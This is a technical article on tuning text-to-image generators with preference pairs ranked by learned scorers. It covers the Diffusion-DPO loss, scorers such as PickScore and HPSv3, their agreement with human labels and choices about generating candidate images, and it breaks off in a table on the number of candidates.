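# Training image generators on preference pairs ranked by learned scorers

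## Preference pairs, image scorers and the training loss

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Developers train it on captioned images from the internet, too many for anyone to curate. The trained network draws well, but its pictures often have problems, such as a missing object or a dull look, that make them not what people wanted. Preference tuning is a second, much shorter round of training meant to correct this. It uses pairs of images made for the same prompt, with one marked as better.

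At first, people marked the preferred image in each pair. Since 2023, some researchers have used scorers instead. A scorer is a network that takes a prompt and an image and returns a number predicting how much people would like the image, how well it matches the prompt or how beautiful it is. The reinforcement learning literature calls a scorer a reward model.

### How a diffusion model learns to remove noise

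Many image generators are diffusion models, and their training recipe goes back to Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Take an image x from the training set. Pick a step t at random between 1 and 1,000, draw a field of random noise ε the same size as the image, and mix the two:

x_t = a_t · x + b_t · ε

At low t the mixture is almost all image, and at t = 1,000 it is almost all noise. The network receives the mixture, the step number and a numerical encoding c of the prompt, and predicts the added noise. The denoising error is the squared distance between the true noise and the prediction, ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, c)‖², and training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce it. To generate an image, the network starts from pure noise and works back through the steps, each time subtracting a portion of the predicted noise and, except at the last step, adding a little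 fresh noise.

The underlying theory prescribes a different weight for the error at each step, but Ho and colleagues got better images by dropping the weights. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs, this reduced the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far generated images are from real ones, from 13.51 to 3.17.

Flow-matching models mix image and noise along a straight line, giving the image weight 1 − t and the noise weight t, for t between 0 and 1. The network learns to predict the velocity along that line, which is the noise minus the image. Flow-matching and diffusion models are similar enough that Lee, Li and colleagues (2025) write one weighted noise-prediction loss that covers most versions of both in *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*.

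Preference tuning can use denoising error as a proxy for probability. Roughly, a model that denoises an image well is likely to produce similar images.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair is one prompt with two images made for it, one marked preferred and the other rejected. The usual human-labelled dataset is Pick-a-Pic, which Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (*Pick-a-Pic*, 2023) gathered through a web app. Users typed a prompt, saw two images, and clicked the better one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the losing image with a new one, and the user chose again. The second version of the dataset holds nearly 58,000 prompts and 850,000 pairs (Karthik, Coskun and colleagues, *Scalable Ranked Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation*, 2024).

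People are not consistent choosers, so any theory of these clicks has to deal in probabilities. The Bradley–Terry model supposes that each image has a hidden worth r for a given prompt, and that the chance of image A beating image B depends only on the gap:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

The function σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two images have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. An image that scores 1 higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 3 higher has a 95% chance. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change these chances, so a score r is meaningful only when compared with another r for the same prompt.

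The Bradley–Terry model makes a fairly strong assumption about people, that their preferences rank all images for a prompt on a single scale. If half the users always pick the photograph and the other half always pick the painting, the model gives each image a 50% chance of being chosen, just as it would if every user picked at random. Lee and colleagues make the more practical objection that a Bradley–Terry score can predict which of two images people choose and still be a poor measure of how good either image is.

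### From DPO to the Diffusion-DPO loss

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, began with language models. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the objective that reinforcement learning from human feedback already used. Find the model p that maximises

average r(x, c) − β · KL(p ‖ p_ref)

Here p_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it stood before tuning. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets the price of straying. This problem has a known exact solution:

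p*(x|c) = p_ref(x|c) · exp(r(x, c)/β) / Z(c)

In words, take the reference model and make each output more likely according to its worth. Z(c) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible output, which is why nobody uses the formula directly. But one can take logarithms and solve for r instead:

r(x, c) = β log [p*(x|c) / p_ref(x|c)] + β log Z(c)

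Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two values of r for the same prompt, so the troublesome Z(c) cancels. What remains is a formula for the probability of a human choice that contains only the tuned model and the reference model. Fitting it to the recorded choices gives the DPO loss, averaged over pairs, with w for the preferred output and l for the rejected one:

L = −log σ( β log [p(x_w|c) / p_ref(x_w|c)] − β log [p(x_l|c) / p_ref(x_l|c)] )

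The procedure is now ordinary supervised training. It needs no separate reward model, and the model being tuned doesn't have to generate images during training.

Computing p(x|c) for a finished image is impractical with a diffusion model, because the probability is a sum over the very many denoising paths that could have led to that image. Wallace and colleagues developed Diffusion-DPO to avoid this computation, and *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, a textbook by Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), sets out the steps. The method applies the preference to whole denoising paths instead of finished images. A path's probability is a product of single-step probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. The method replaces that sum with the term for one randomly chosen step, multiplied by the number of steps. By Jensen's inequality, the new loss is an upper bound on the intended one. Because each step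 is Gaussian, the log-ratio reduces to a difference of squared denoising errors. In practice, the noisy images come from adding noise to the finished image, because the generator's own path to it is unknown.

After all that, the loss is surprisingly plain. For each image, take the tuned model's denoising error minus the reference model's:

s(x) = ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, c)‖² − ‖ε − ε_ref(x_t, c)‖²

A negative s means that the tuned model now denoises this image better than it used to. The loss, in the form Karthik and colleagues give, is

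L = −log σ( −β [ s(x_w) − s(x_l) ] )

Suppose β is 10 and the reference model's errors are 0.50 on the preferred image and 0.60 on the rejected one. After training, the tuned model's errors are 0.40 and 0.65. Then s is −0.10 for the preferred image and +0.05 for the rejected one, and the difference is −0.15. Multiplying by −10 gives 1.5, the sigmoid of 1.5 is 0.82, and its negative logarithm is 0.20. The table compares this case with three others.

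| Situation | Error on preferred (reference 0.50) | Error on rejected (reference 0.60) | s(x_w) − s(x_l) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Better on preferred, worse on rejected | 0.40 | 0.65 | −0.15 | 0.20 |
| Worse on preferred, better on rejected | 0.55 | 0.50 | +0.15 | 1.70 |
| Worse on both | 0.55 | 0.80 | −0.15 | 0.20 |

The last row is a little alarming because a model that has become worse at denoising both images gets the same 0.20, provided it has become much worse on the loser. Karthik and colleagues describe the loss as improving denoising for the winner and worsening it for the loser. That is the intention, but the loss depends only on the gap between the two changes.

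Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO also weights the push from each pair by how wrongly the tuned model currently orders it. In the example, the weight is 0.5 before training, 0.18 once the model orders the pair correctly and 0.82 when it has the order backwards. They report that a version without this weighting can make a language model degenerate. The weighting is a drawback when labels are imperfect, because a mislabelled pair keeps a large weight if the rest of the data train the model towards the opposite order.

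With the same gap of −0.15, the loss at β = 100 is about 0.0000003, so further training on the pair can barely lower it. At β = 1 the loss is 0.62, and the model has to move much further from the reference to bring it down. A small β therefore permits large changes, which Lai and colleagues connect with lower diversity, unstable training and reward hacking, where the scorer's number rises without a matching rise in what people value. Comparing published values of β takes some care because papers write the multiplier differently. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Jiang, Wen and Liu, 2026) keeps the number of steps and a step weight as separate factors beside β, while Karthik and colleagues write β alone.

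For flow-matching models, the loss uses velocity error instead of noise error. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) derived this loss in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* and found that β should shrink as (1 − t)², reaching zero at the noisiest end. When they tried this on video generators, it led to reward hacking and visual artefacts. Keeping β constant worked better on every quality they measured. They credit the idea to Ho and colleagues, who had dropped weights from the original diffusion loss.

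Diffusion-DPO can also go wrong with perfect labels. Jiang and colleagues trained a tiny diffusion model on points in a plane, drawn from eight clusters, four marked good and four bad. Although every label was correct, the tuned model missed the ideal distribution, and with long training it overfitted and collapsed onto part of it. So when a generator tuned on scorer labels turns out badly, the scorer is only one possible cause.

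### How human choices train a scorer

Training a scorer uses the Bradley–Terry formula more directly than DPO does. A network with weights φ reads the prompt and an image and outputs r, and training minimises

L = −log σ( r_φ(x_w, c) − r_φ(x_l, c) )

over pairs that people have labelled. Each update raises the winner's number relative to the loser's, by more when the network had the pair wrong.

PickScore, which Kirstain and colleagues trained on Pick-a-Pic, is a typical scorer. They started from CLIP-H, a network already trained to match images with captions. One half of the network turns the prompt into a list of numbers and the other half does the same for the image. The score is the inner product of the two lists, multiplied by a learned constant. They trained it on 583,747 examples from 4,375 users. They kept ties, setting the target to 50% for each image, and gave less weight to each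 example whose prompt appeared in many others, so that a few popular prompts would not dominate. Training took under an hour on eight A100 GPUs.

On 500 held-out examples, PickScore predicted the user's choice with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for human experts and 60.8% for untuned CLIP-H. Random guessing scored 56.8%, which is above half because the scoring rule gives partial credit around ties. Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's result superhuman, but this is somewhat overstated. The experts were friends and colleagues of the researchers, and they judged images for other people's prompts without knowing what those people had in mind. PickScore's lead of 2.5 points is also only about a dozen examples out of 500. A safer conclusion is that PickScore predicts a stranger's preferences about as well as another person can, and that neither is very accurate.

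A scorer can be trained on pairwise preferences or on ratings of individual images, for example from 1 to 5. Liu and colleagues had both kinds of label for videos, from the same annotators, and found that the pairwise scorer was more accurate at every training set size. Their explanation is that annotators can often say which of two clips is better even when they gave both the same rating. They also found that a plain Bradley–Terry scorer tends to give clearly different scores to clips that people had called equal, and that adding an explicit probability for ties largely fixes this.

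### Ranking the images once, before training

The Diffusion-DPO loss doesn't depend on who chose x_w over x_l, so a trained scorer can replace human annotators. Someone generates several candidate images for each prompt and sorts them by the scorer's ratings. A higher-scoring and a lower-scoring candidate then form a preference pair, or the whole order becomes a ranked list. Because these labels are saved before training, the scorer isn't needed during training, which proceeds just as it would with human labels. Karthik and colleagues built their dataset, Syn-Pic, this way, using five scorers to rank images from four generators.

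DPO was attractive because it removed the reward model, but labelling pairs with a scorer brings the reward model back one stage earlier. Training still avoids reinforcement learning. Because the scorer runs before training, it can be slow or combine several networks, and it doesn't need to be differentiable. The plain pairwise loss uses only the ranking within each pair, so a pair with nearly equal scores counts the same as one with very different scores.

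Other methods run the scorer throughout training. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) surveys them. DPOK, DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO use reinforcement learning, in which the generator makes new images, the scorer rates them, and the update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. DRaFT and AlignProp pass the scorer's gradient back through the denoising steps into the generator, which takes a lot of memory and requires a differentiable scorer. Live scoring always rates the generator's current images, while a fixed set of pairs can become outdated as the generator changes. But live scoring also gives the optimiser repeated chances to find images that the scorer overrates. With labels made in advance, the scorer's direct mistakes are limited to the images already in the dataset. The other main argument for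 labelling in advance was that it needed fewer computing resources, but this argument has weakened since DanceGRPO showed stable training on large generators such as FLUX.

Papers that use scorer labels tend to stress that they need no human annotation. Karthik and colleagues write of improving generators "purely from AI feedback". It's true that no person ranked the new images. But PickScore, one of their five scorers, is a summary of clicks by a few thousand people who came to a web app from Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit, and Syn-Pic takes its prompts from Pick-a-Pic as well. Human judgement is still there, inside the scorer, along with whatever the network got wrong in learning it. (A few scorers have no such clicks behind them. VQAScore, for instance, relies on a vision-language model's answer to whether the image shows what the prompt describes, so the human contribution lies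 further back, in that model's own training data.)

### Measuring the tuned generator

Papers on this topic most often report the win rate, the share of prompts for which a scorer rates the tuned generator's image above the original generator's. If the same scorer labelled the training data, a high win rate mostly shows that the generator learned to produce images that scorer prefers. Held-out evaluators, which are measures not used in the labelling, provide stronger evidence of improvement.

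GenEval runs object detectors on the generated images to check whether they contain the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. T2I-CompBench tests compositional prompts, such as those that give different colours to different objects or place one object beside another. DPG-Bench uses long, detailed prompts. Its DSG score is computed by breaking each prompt into simple questions, which a vision-language model answers about the image. Q-Align, a vision-language model trained on human ratings, scores visual quality without using the prompt. DSG and VQAScore both work by question answering, so a good DSG score is weaker evidence that a generator follows prompts well if its training labels came partly from VQAScore.

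## What the common scorers measure

Most people who want scorer labels download an existing scorer, and about ten are in common use. Seven of these predict overall human preference, VQAScore and CLIPScore measure prompt match, and LAION Aesthetic measures beauty. Each returns a single number, but these numbers don't measure the same quantity, because a scorer's output depends on who judged its training images, what question those people answered and which generators made the images.

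### Ten scorers and their training data

A scorer starts from a backbone, a network already trained to relate images to text. CLIP, which underlies PickScore, processes the prompt and the image separately, while BLIP mixes image features into its processing of the text. The newest scorers use vision-language models, which are language models that also accept images and are several times larger than CLIP.

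CLIPScore is the cosine similarity between CLIP's encodings of the prompt and the image, with no training on preferences. LAION Aesthetic applies a small predictor to CLIP's image encoding and does not use the prompt. VQAScore, introduced in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024), is the probability a question-answering model assigns to "Yes" when asked whether the image shows what the prompt describes.

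HPSv2, like PickScore, is CLIP fine-tuned on human choices. For *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) hired 57 contractors to rank images from several generators, along with some real photographs. In the training set, one annotator ranked each group of four images. Each ranking gives six pairs, so 107,515 groups yielded 645,090 choices. The test set contains another 153,000 choices, with ten annotators ranking each group. HPSv2.1 is a later release, retrained by the same team.

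ImageReward has fewer labels but a more elaborate annotation process. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) recruited annotators through a professional company, trained and tested them, and had inspectors double-check their work. MPS, from *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), can score an image on several dimensions. The user names one, such as aesthetics, and the network drops unrelated prompt words before scoring.

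*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) combined 652,000 new comparisons with 250,000 pairs from HPSv2's dataset, 350,000 from Pick-a-Pic, 120,000 from ImageReward and 150,000 choices by users of the Midjourney image service. Its successor, *HPSv3++* (2026), adds 212,000 pairs made with a newer generator, Qwen-Image.

UnifiedReward covers the widest range of tasks. *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (2025) describes one model that judges generated images and videos, as well as answers to questions about existing ones. A follow-up, *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), trains the model to reason step by step before judging.

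| Scorer | Backbone | Training labels | Who judged | What they judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | CLIP-H | 583,747 choices | 4,375 web-app users | Which image they preferred, ties allowed |
| ImageReward | BLIP | 136,892 pairs | Trained, hired annotators | Prompt match, fidelity and harmlessness, then an overall ranking |
| HPSv2 | CLIP-H | 645,090 choices | 57 contractors | Beauty and fidelity first, prompt match in close cases |
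| MPS | CLIP | 918,315 choices | Annotators | Aesthetics, prompt match, detail and overall preference, separately |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL-7B | About 1.5 million pairs | 9 to 19 annotators per new pair, plus the people behind the older data | Detail, artistry, beauty and prompt match, all in one choice |
| HPSv3++ | Qwen3-VL-8B | 212,000 pairs on top of HPSv3's training | Annotators, with automatic filtering | Beauty and prompt match, separately |
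| UnifiedReward | A vision-language model | Pooled data from image and video tasks | Varies by task | Varies by task |
| VQAScore | A question-answering model | No preference labels | Nobody | Whether the image shows the prompt |
| CLIPScore | CLIP | No preference labels | Nobody | Similarity of image and prompt |
| LAION Aesthetic | CLIP-L | Ratings in two datasets, AVA and Simulacra | Raters of photographs and of generated images | Beauty, without the prompt |

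### How the question shapes the score

Pick-a-Pic's users judged images for their own prompts and had no criteria to follow. Their choices capture what they wanted, including things they never put into the prompt, but the dataset mixes thousands of different tastes. It records which user made each choice, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses those records to fit personalised predictors for the 631 users with the most pairs. PickScore uses one scale for everybody. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that it often picks a more attractive image than untuned CLIP does, even though that image sometimes follows the prompt less closely.

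ImageReward's annotators marked faults such as distorted bodies, rated each image from 1 to 7 for prompt match, fidelity and overall quality, and then ranked the images. Fidelity meant that things have their proper shape, so a unicorn has one horn and Spider-Man has two legs. When the criteria conflicted, fidelity and harmlessness usually outweighed prompt match, unless one image clearly matched the prompt better and was only slightly worse otherwise.

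The HPSv2 instructions give image quality even more priority over prompt match. Annotators were to choose the more beautiful and better-made image even if the other fit the prompt better, and to consider prompt match only when the two looked about equally good. In one worked example, for a cat with two horns on its head, they were to prefer a well-drawn cat with elf ears instead of horns over a blurry, malformed alternative. The HPSv3 guideline listed detail, artistry, aesthetics and text together and included the warning "do not only consider the text and image correlation".

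A high score from most of these networks is weak evidence that an image contains what the prompt requested. Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Arena-T2I Hard* by splitting prompts into yes/no questions and having a vision-language model answer them about each image. When they tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium by reinforcement learning with HPSv3 as the only reward, the HPSv3 score rose by 33%, while the share of "yes" answers fell by roughly 14%. Even a scorer that perfectly predicted user votes on a public leaderboard would judge prompt match poorly, because those votes also diverge from it. Among 11 commercial generators, recraft-v4 came fourth on the yes/no questions but stands only 29th on the leaderboard.

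### How often scorers agree with people

Researchers usually test a scorer on image pairs it didn't train on and count how often its choice matches the human label. Ma and colleagues compared eight scorers this way on four test sets. HPDv2 and HPDv3 are the datasets behind HPSv2 and HPSv3. The last row comes from *HPSv3++*.

| Agreement with people (%) | HPDv3 | HPDv2 | Pick-a-Pic | ImageReward test set |
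|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned CLIP-H | 48.6 | 65.1 | 60.8 | 57.1 |
| LAION Aesthetic | 59.9 | 76.8 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| ImageReward | 58.6 | 74.0 | 61.1 | 65.1 |
| PickScore | 65.6 | 79.8 | 70.5 | 61.6 |
| HPSv2 | 65.3 | 83.3 | 63.8 | 65.7 |
| MPS | 64.3 | 83.5 | 63.1 | 67.5 |
| HPSv3 | 76.9 | 85.4 | 72.8 | 66.8 |
| HPSv3++ | 86.7 | – | 70.5 | 66.0 |

That comparison doesn't include UnifiedReward, whose own paper reports 54.8% or 70.9% on a benchmark of generated images, depending on how one counts ties. The Pick-a-Pic column also needs careful reading, because several of its figures come from Kirstain and colleagues, who used the scoring rule that gives random guessing 56.8%.

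In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, 35,000 scorer labels differ from the person's choice if agreement is 65%, and 15,000 do if it is 85%.

Not all of these are mistakes, because people contradict each other too. Two of ImageReward's annotators agreed on only 65.3% of pairs. Suppose that every pair has a majority favourite, that each person picks it with probability q, and that people err independently. Two people then agree with probability

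q² + (1 − q)²

Setting this to 0.653 gives a q of about 0.78. A scorer that picks the majority favourite with probability s agrees with one person with probability

s · q + (1 − s)(1 − q)

For ImageReward's 65.1%, s is about 0.77. On these assumptions, about 23 in 100 of the scorer's labels go against the majority, rather than the 35 implied by its raw accuracy, and the scorer is roughly as reliable as one annotator. Even a scorer that always picked the majority favourite would reach only 78% on this test. This correction is rough because real pairs vary in difficulty, but it helps explain why no scorer in the table scores above 67.5% on ImageReward's test set.

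People agree more often on HPDv2. One annotator matched another on 78.1% of its pairs and matched the group's averaged ranking on 85.0%, so HPSv2's 83.3% is close to what a single person achieves. The pairs are also easier. Many compare an image from a crude early generator with one from a good generator, and HPSv2 is right on 98.8% of pairs that compare Stable Diffusion 2.0 with the much weaker GLIDE. On pairs that compare Stable Diffusion 2.0 with 1.4, its accuracy falls to 72.0%, and agreement between people falls from 93.1% to 65.2%. Ranking several candidates from one generator mostly involves close comparisons like these, so the 83.3% figure overstates HPSv2's accuracy at that task.

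In the table, LAION Aesthetic agrees with people on 76.8% of HPDv2 pairs, more than ImageReward does, even though it doesn't take the prompt as input. On Pick-a-Pic it does no better than chance. The instruction to put beauty first probably explains part of this difference, and the pairs that match strong generators against weak ones explain some of the rest.

Training data matters even when the network stays the same. Ma and colleagues trained their HPSv3 network on one older dataset at a time, and each version did better on the kind of judgement it had learned from. The version trained only on Pick-a-Pic reached 70.6% on Pick-a-Pic and 61.0% on ImageReward's test set. The version trained only on ImageReward's data reached 64.4% on Pick-a-Pic and 65.5% on ImageReward's test set.

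Scorers look much better when they rank whole generators than when they rank individual pairs of images. HPSv2's ranking of 11 generators had a correlation of 0.87 with the human ranking, although it gets only 65.3% of individual HPDv3 pairs right. Averaging over thousands of images cancels many errors. Labels for training pairs aren't averaged this way, so a scorer's success as a benchmark is weak evidence that it labels pairs reliably.

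### Why scorers age

The older scorers do far worse on HPDv3, which includes images from newer generators such as FLUX.1-dev, than on HPDv2. PickScore drops by 14 points, HPSv2 by 18 and MPS by 19. Untuned CLIP falls to slightly below chance.

These scorers learned mainly from images made by early generators, whose failures were easy to see. Xu and colleagues' annotators found distorted or missing body parts in 21% of the images they examined. A network can predict many human choices in such data by detecting obvious faults. When both images are well made, the choice depends on finer differences that the training data rarely isolated. The test sets differ in more than age, since HPDv3 also includes high-quality photographs.

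A scorer can misjudge images from generators that were absent from its training data, even older ones. On pairs comparing VQGAN+CLIP with VQ-Diffusion, two early generators that HPSv2 wasn't trained on, it picked the image people preferred only 51.5% of the time. VQGAN+CLIP makes a picture by optimising it against CLIP, which is also HPSv2's backbone, so its pictures may score well for reasons that people don't see.

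HPSv3 improved accuracy with newer training images and a larger backbone, and the gain depended on both. A CLIP backbone trained under the same conditions reached 63.5% on HPDv3, and the large Qwen2-VL backbone trained on HPDv2 alone reached 66.6%. The new data and the large backbone together reached 76.9%. HPSv3 also predicts a mean and a spread for each score instead of a single value, so training can account for unreliable labels. This added 0.6 points on HPDv3 and 2.2 on Pick-a-Pic.

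HPSv3 is also becoming outdated. *HPSv3++* reports that, among images made for the same prompt, HPSv3's scores had a standard deviation of 3.53 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a familiar generator, but 2.79 for the unfamiliar Qwen-Image. Training the scorer on Qwen-Image pairs doubled the standard deviation for Qwen-Image to 5.63 and barely changed the one for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

That training had two stages. The first teaches the network the new preferences without erasing the old ones. At each step, the method computes one gradient from new data, g_new, and another from HPDv3, g_ref. If they conflict, meaning that their inner product is negative, it removes the conflicting part:

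g = g_new − (g_new · g_ref / ‖g_ref‖²) · g_ref

In the second stage, the scorer also receives the current reinforcement learning step and an estimate of the generator's ability, inferred from the image. This stage adds training on unlabelled groups of images, with a loss that pushes the scores within a group apart. Accuracy on HPDv3 rose from 76.5% after the first stage to 86.7% after the second.

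Some of that jump may come from the network recognising the stronger generator, which is a useful hint because HPDv3 pairs usually come from different generators. But that hint is of little use when one generator made both pictures, and in a test where Qwen-Image made both, the second stage still raised accuracy on prompt match from 79.8% to 88.1%.

The new test set somewhat favors automatic judges, because the team discarded a human label whenever both HPSv3 and another vision-language model disagreed with it. This removed about a third of the prompt-match labels and 29% of the beauty labels across the training and test pairs. Better evidence comes from 12 people who judged images for 100 prompts. They preferred a generator tuned with HPSv3++ over one tuned with HPSv3 in 77.5% of comparisons.

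### Why raw scores don't compare

HPSv2 and HPSv3 use different scales, so a score of 27 from HPSv2 is not better than a score of 6 from HPSv3. *Follow-Your-Preference* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) ran nine scorers on the output of BrushNet, a model that fills in missing parts of images. The table gives the average scores on two benchmarks.

| Scorer | BrushBench | EditBench | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
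| HPSv2 | 27.5 | 23.1 | 4.4 |
| PickScore | 22.1 | 20.6 | 1.5 |
| ImageReward | 12.7 | −1.3 | 14.0 |
| LAION Aesthetic | 6.4 | 5.4 | 1.0 |
| HPSv3 | 5.7 | 0.4 | 5.3 |
| UnifiedReward | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |

If these scores were simply added, ImageReward would dominate the total because its scores vary most. Units can also differ for a single scorer. For example, VQAScore is a probability between 0 and 1, but the same comparison reports it as 9.06.

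Scores from different scorers aren't directly comparable, largely because Bradley–Terry training leaves the zero point arbitrary. The size of a gap between two scores also depends on the network's output scale, and developers may rescale scores for publication. Wu and colleagues, for example, multiply a cosine similarity by 100. LAION Aesthetic predicts ratings and VQAScore predicts an answer, so their units have different meanings.

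Comparing scores across prompts is risky even with a single scorer. HPSv3 gives the generator Kolors an average of 11.8 for characters and 9.9 for natural scenery. Kolors may be better at drawing people, or prompts about people may get higher scores in general. Any method that combines scorers therefore has to convert their outputs to a common scale first, preferably one prompt at a time.

### Which scorer suits which purpose

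The case for prompt-match scorers is strongest when a generator leaves out objects or gives them the wrong colours. In *GenAI-Bench* (2024), picking the image with the highest VQAScore from a few candidates improved human ratings of prompt match more than using the other scoring methods did. Long prompts may need a separate question about each detail. The model that Ban and colleagues chose for their yes/no checks agreed with a human annotator on 91.9% of answers. That is well above the usual agreement on preferences, which are harder to settle than questions of fact. Neither VQAScore nor the yes/no checks reward an image for looking good.

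HPSv3 and HPSv3++ are the strongest candidates for measuring general appeal when the images come from a recent generator. However, both take a lot of compute to run on millions of images, and HPSv3's terms forbid commercial use. HPSv3++ also takes a reinforcement-learning step as an input, and there is no obvious value to give it when ranking images once before training. PickScore and HPSv2 are much smaller and remain reasonable choices for older generators. PickScore is closer to what users choose for themselves, while HPSv2 is closer to what hired annotators consider a well-made picture.

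ImageReward suits a builder who worries about malformed bodies or harmful content, because its annotators were explicitly told to penalise both. MPS lets a builder favour one quality, such as detail, without accepting a preset balance between qualities. UnifiedReward is convenient for projects that include video. LAION Aesthetic works better as a supplement than as the only scorer, since it can't detect a missing object and, according to Ma and colleagues, strongly favours oil paintings. CLIPScore is a poor choice for close comparisons. However, Shen and colleagues found that a poor evaluator can sometimes produce useful training pairs.

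A held-out evaluator can share training data with the scorer that labelled the preference pairs. HPSv3 was trained partly on the data used to train PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2. If any of those three labelled the pairs, a higher HPSv3 score is only partly independent evidence that the generator improved.

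## Generating the images to be ranked, and the cost

After choosing a scorer, the builder must choose the prompts, generators, number of candidates per prompt, resolution and sampler settings used to make the images it will rank. These choices limit what the trained model can learn from the labels, because the best candidate in a poor batch still becomes the preferred image.

For Syn-Pic, Karthik and colleagues ran each prompt once through each of four openly available generators: SDXL, SD3-Medium, PixArt-Σ and Stable Cascade. Lee and colleagues instead ran each prompt 16 times through the generator they meant to tune with their method, CaPO. They took their prompts from DiffusionDB, a large public gallery of prompts for image generators.

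| | Syn-Pic | CaPO |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 58,000 from Pick-a-Pic | 100,000 from DiffusionDB |
| Generators | Four | Only the one being tuned |
| Candidates per prompt | 4 | 16 |
| Images | 232,000 in all | 1.6 million for each tuned generator |
| What differs between candidates | The generator and the starting noise | The starting noise |

### Choosing prompts

Karthik and colleagues reused Pick-a-Pic's prompts so that they could compare their results fairly with earlier work on human labels. These prompts are also closer to how people use image generators than the usual alternative, captions from the MS-COCO photograph collection. Kirstain and colleagues point out that those captions describe everyday scenes, while people mostly use image generators to make fiction. Karthik and colleagues list as a limitation that their dataset covers only what Pick-a-Pic's users asked for. Some of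 those requests were for explicit images. Kirstain and colleagues blocked a list of phrases and banned offenders, but they acknowledge that some explicit prompts and images remain, so a builder should filter again.

Anyone reusing these prompts should also leave out the 500 that Kirstain and colleagues reserved for testing. Later papers, including *FestDPO* (2026) and *Linear-DPO* (2026), still evaluate on them.

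Prompts can also come from photographs. Ma and colleagues collected 57,759 photographs, keeping the top 10% by aesthetic score within each category so that the filter would not remove plain subjects such as products. They used vision-language models' descriptions of these photographs as prompts for the generators.

Some prompts are so hard that every candidate fails, and the label then only ranks one failure above another. To limit this, *EditHF-1M* (2026), which tunes a model that edits images on request, dropped instructions on which all the editing models scored low from one dataset. In another, it sorted the pairs by the winner's score and discarded the lower half, leaving 18,000 pairs. Both filters rely on the scorer, so any kind of picture it underrates will also become rarer in the training data.

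### One generator or several

Karthik and colleagues tested the effect of mixing generators by building a similar dataset from SDXL alone, varying only the random seed between images. They then tuned SDXL on each dataset with RankDPO, their version of Diffusion-DPO for ranked lists. DSG and VQAScore measure how well an image matches its prompt, and Q-Align measures visual quality.

| Images used to tune SDXL | DSG | VQAScore | Q-Align |
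|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.65 | 84.33 | 0.72 |
| SDXL only | 78.40 | 86.76 | 0.74 |
| Four generators | 79.26 | 87.52 | 0.81 |

SDXL's own images produced about four fifths of the DSG gain but less than a quarter of the Q-Align gain. This is likely because SDXL includes everything in the prompt on some tries but not others, so a few images made from the same prompt usually differ in how well they follow it. Its images probably vary less in visual quality, so improving that requires training data with pictures SDXL would rarely make.

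PixArt-Σ and Stable Cascade are more likely sources of the extra polish than SD3-Medium. Although SD3-Medium is the best of the four at following prompts, its own Q-Align score is only 0.67, lower than SDXL's. The labels mattered too, since ordinary Diffusion-DPO on the four-generator images with random labels reached only 0.74.

Images from other generators may also help the tuned one learn skills it lacks. Lee and colleagues found it difficult to improve how SDXL renders words using only SDXL's own images, which they attribute to the original model's limits. Karthik and colleagues show examples in which SDXL writes more legibly after training on Syn-Pic, but these are only modest evidence that other generators' images help, because they chose the examples themselves.

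A generator that is already the strongest in the mix has less to gain. On the same data, SD3-Medium's DSG score rose from 85.54 to 86.78 and its Q-Align score from 0.67 to 0.68. Its developers had also already tuned it with DPO on 3 million human preferences, which left less room for improvement. Those preferences are another way human judgement enters a dataset that nobody labelled by hand.

The main risk in mixing generators is that the labels may mostly reflect which generator made each image. Syn-Pic has one image per generator for each prompt, so every pair compares two generators. Suppose the scorers prefer generator A to generator B on 85% of prompts. A rule that always picked A's image would reproduce 85% of those labels without using the prompt or the images' content. Training could then lower the loss by making SDXL's output look more like A's in general, without teaching it much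 about which image suits which prompt.

Syn-Pic seems to work partly through this kind of imitation. When Karthik and colleagues fine-tuned SDXL on only the winning images, its Q-Align score already reached 0.78. Imitating a better generator is useful if the aim is to make SDXL's images look better, but it is different from learning human preferences. Results from the SDXL-only dataset are better evidence of learning preferences, because the labels can't depend on which generator made an image and prompt match still improved.

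Human-labelled data can have the same problem. Pick-a-Pic mixes images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 and versions of SDXL, and its users usually preferred Dreamlike Photoreal to Stable Diffusion 2.1. A builder can check for this before training by counting how often each generator wins. If one nearly always wins, the builder can make two or more images with each generator and pair images from the same one.

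### How many candidates

Generating more candidates for a prompt makes the best image better and the worst one worse, but with diminishing returns. If the scores for one prompt follow a bell curve, statistical theory gives the average gap between the highest and lowest in standard deviations. The table applies this calculation to 100,000 prompts.

| Candidates per prompt | Images to generate | Possible pairs per prompt | Average gap between best and worst |
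|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 400,000 | 6 | 2.06 |
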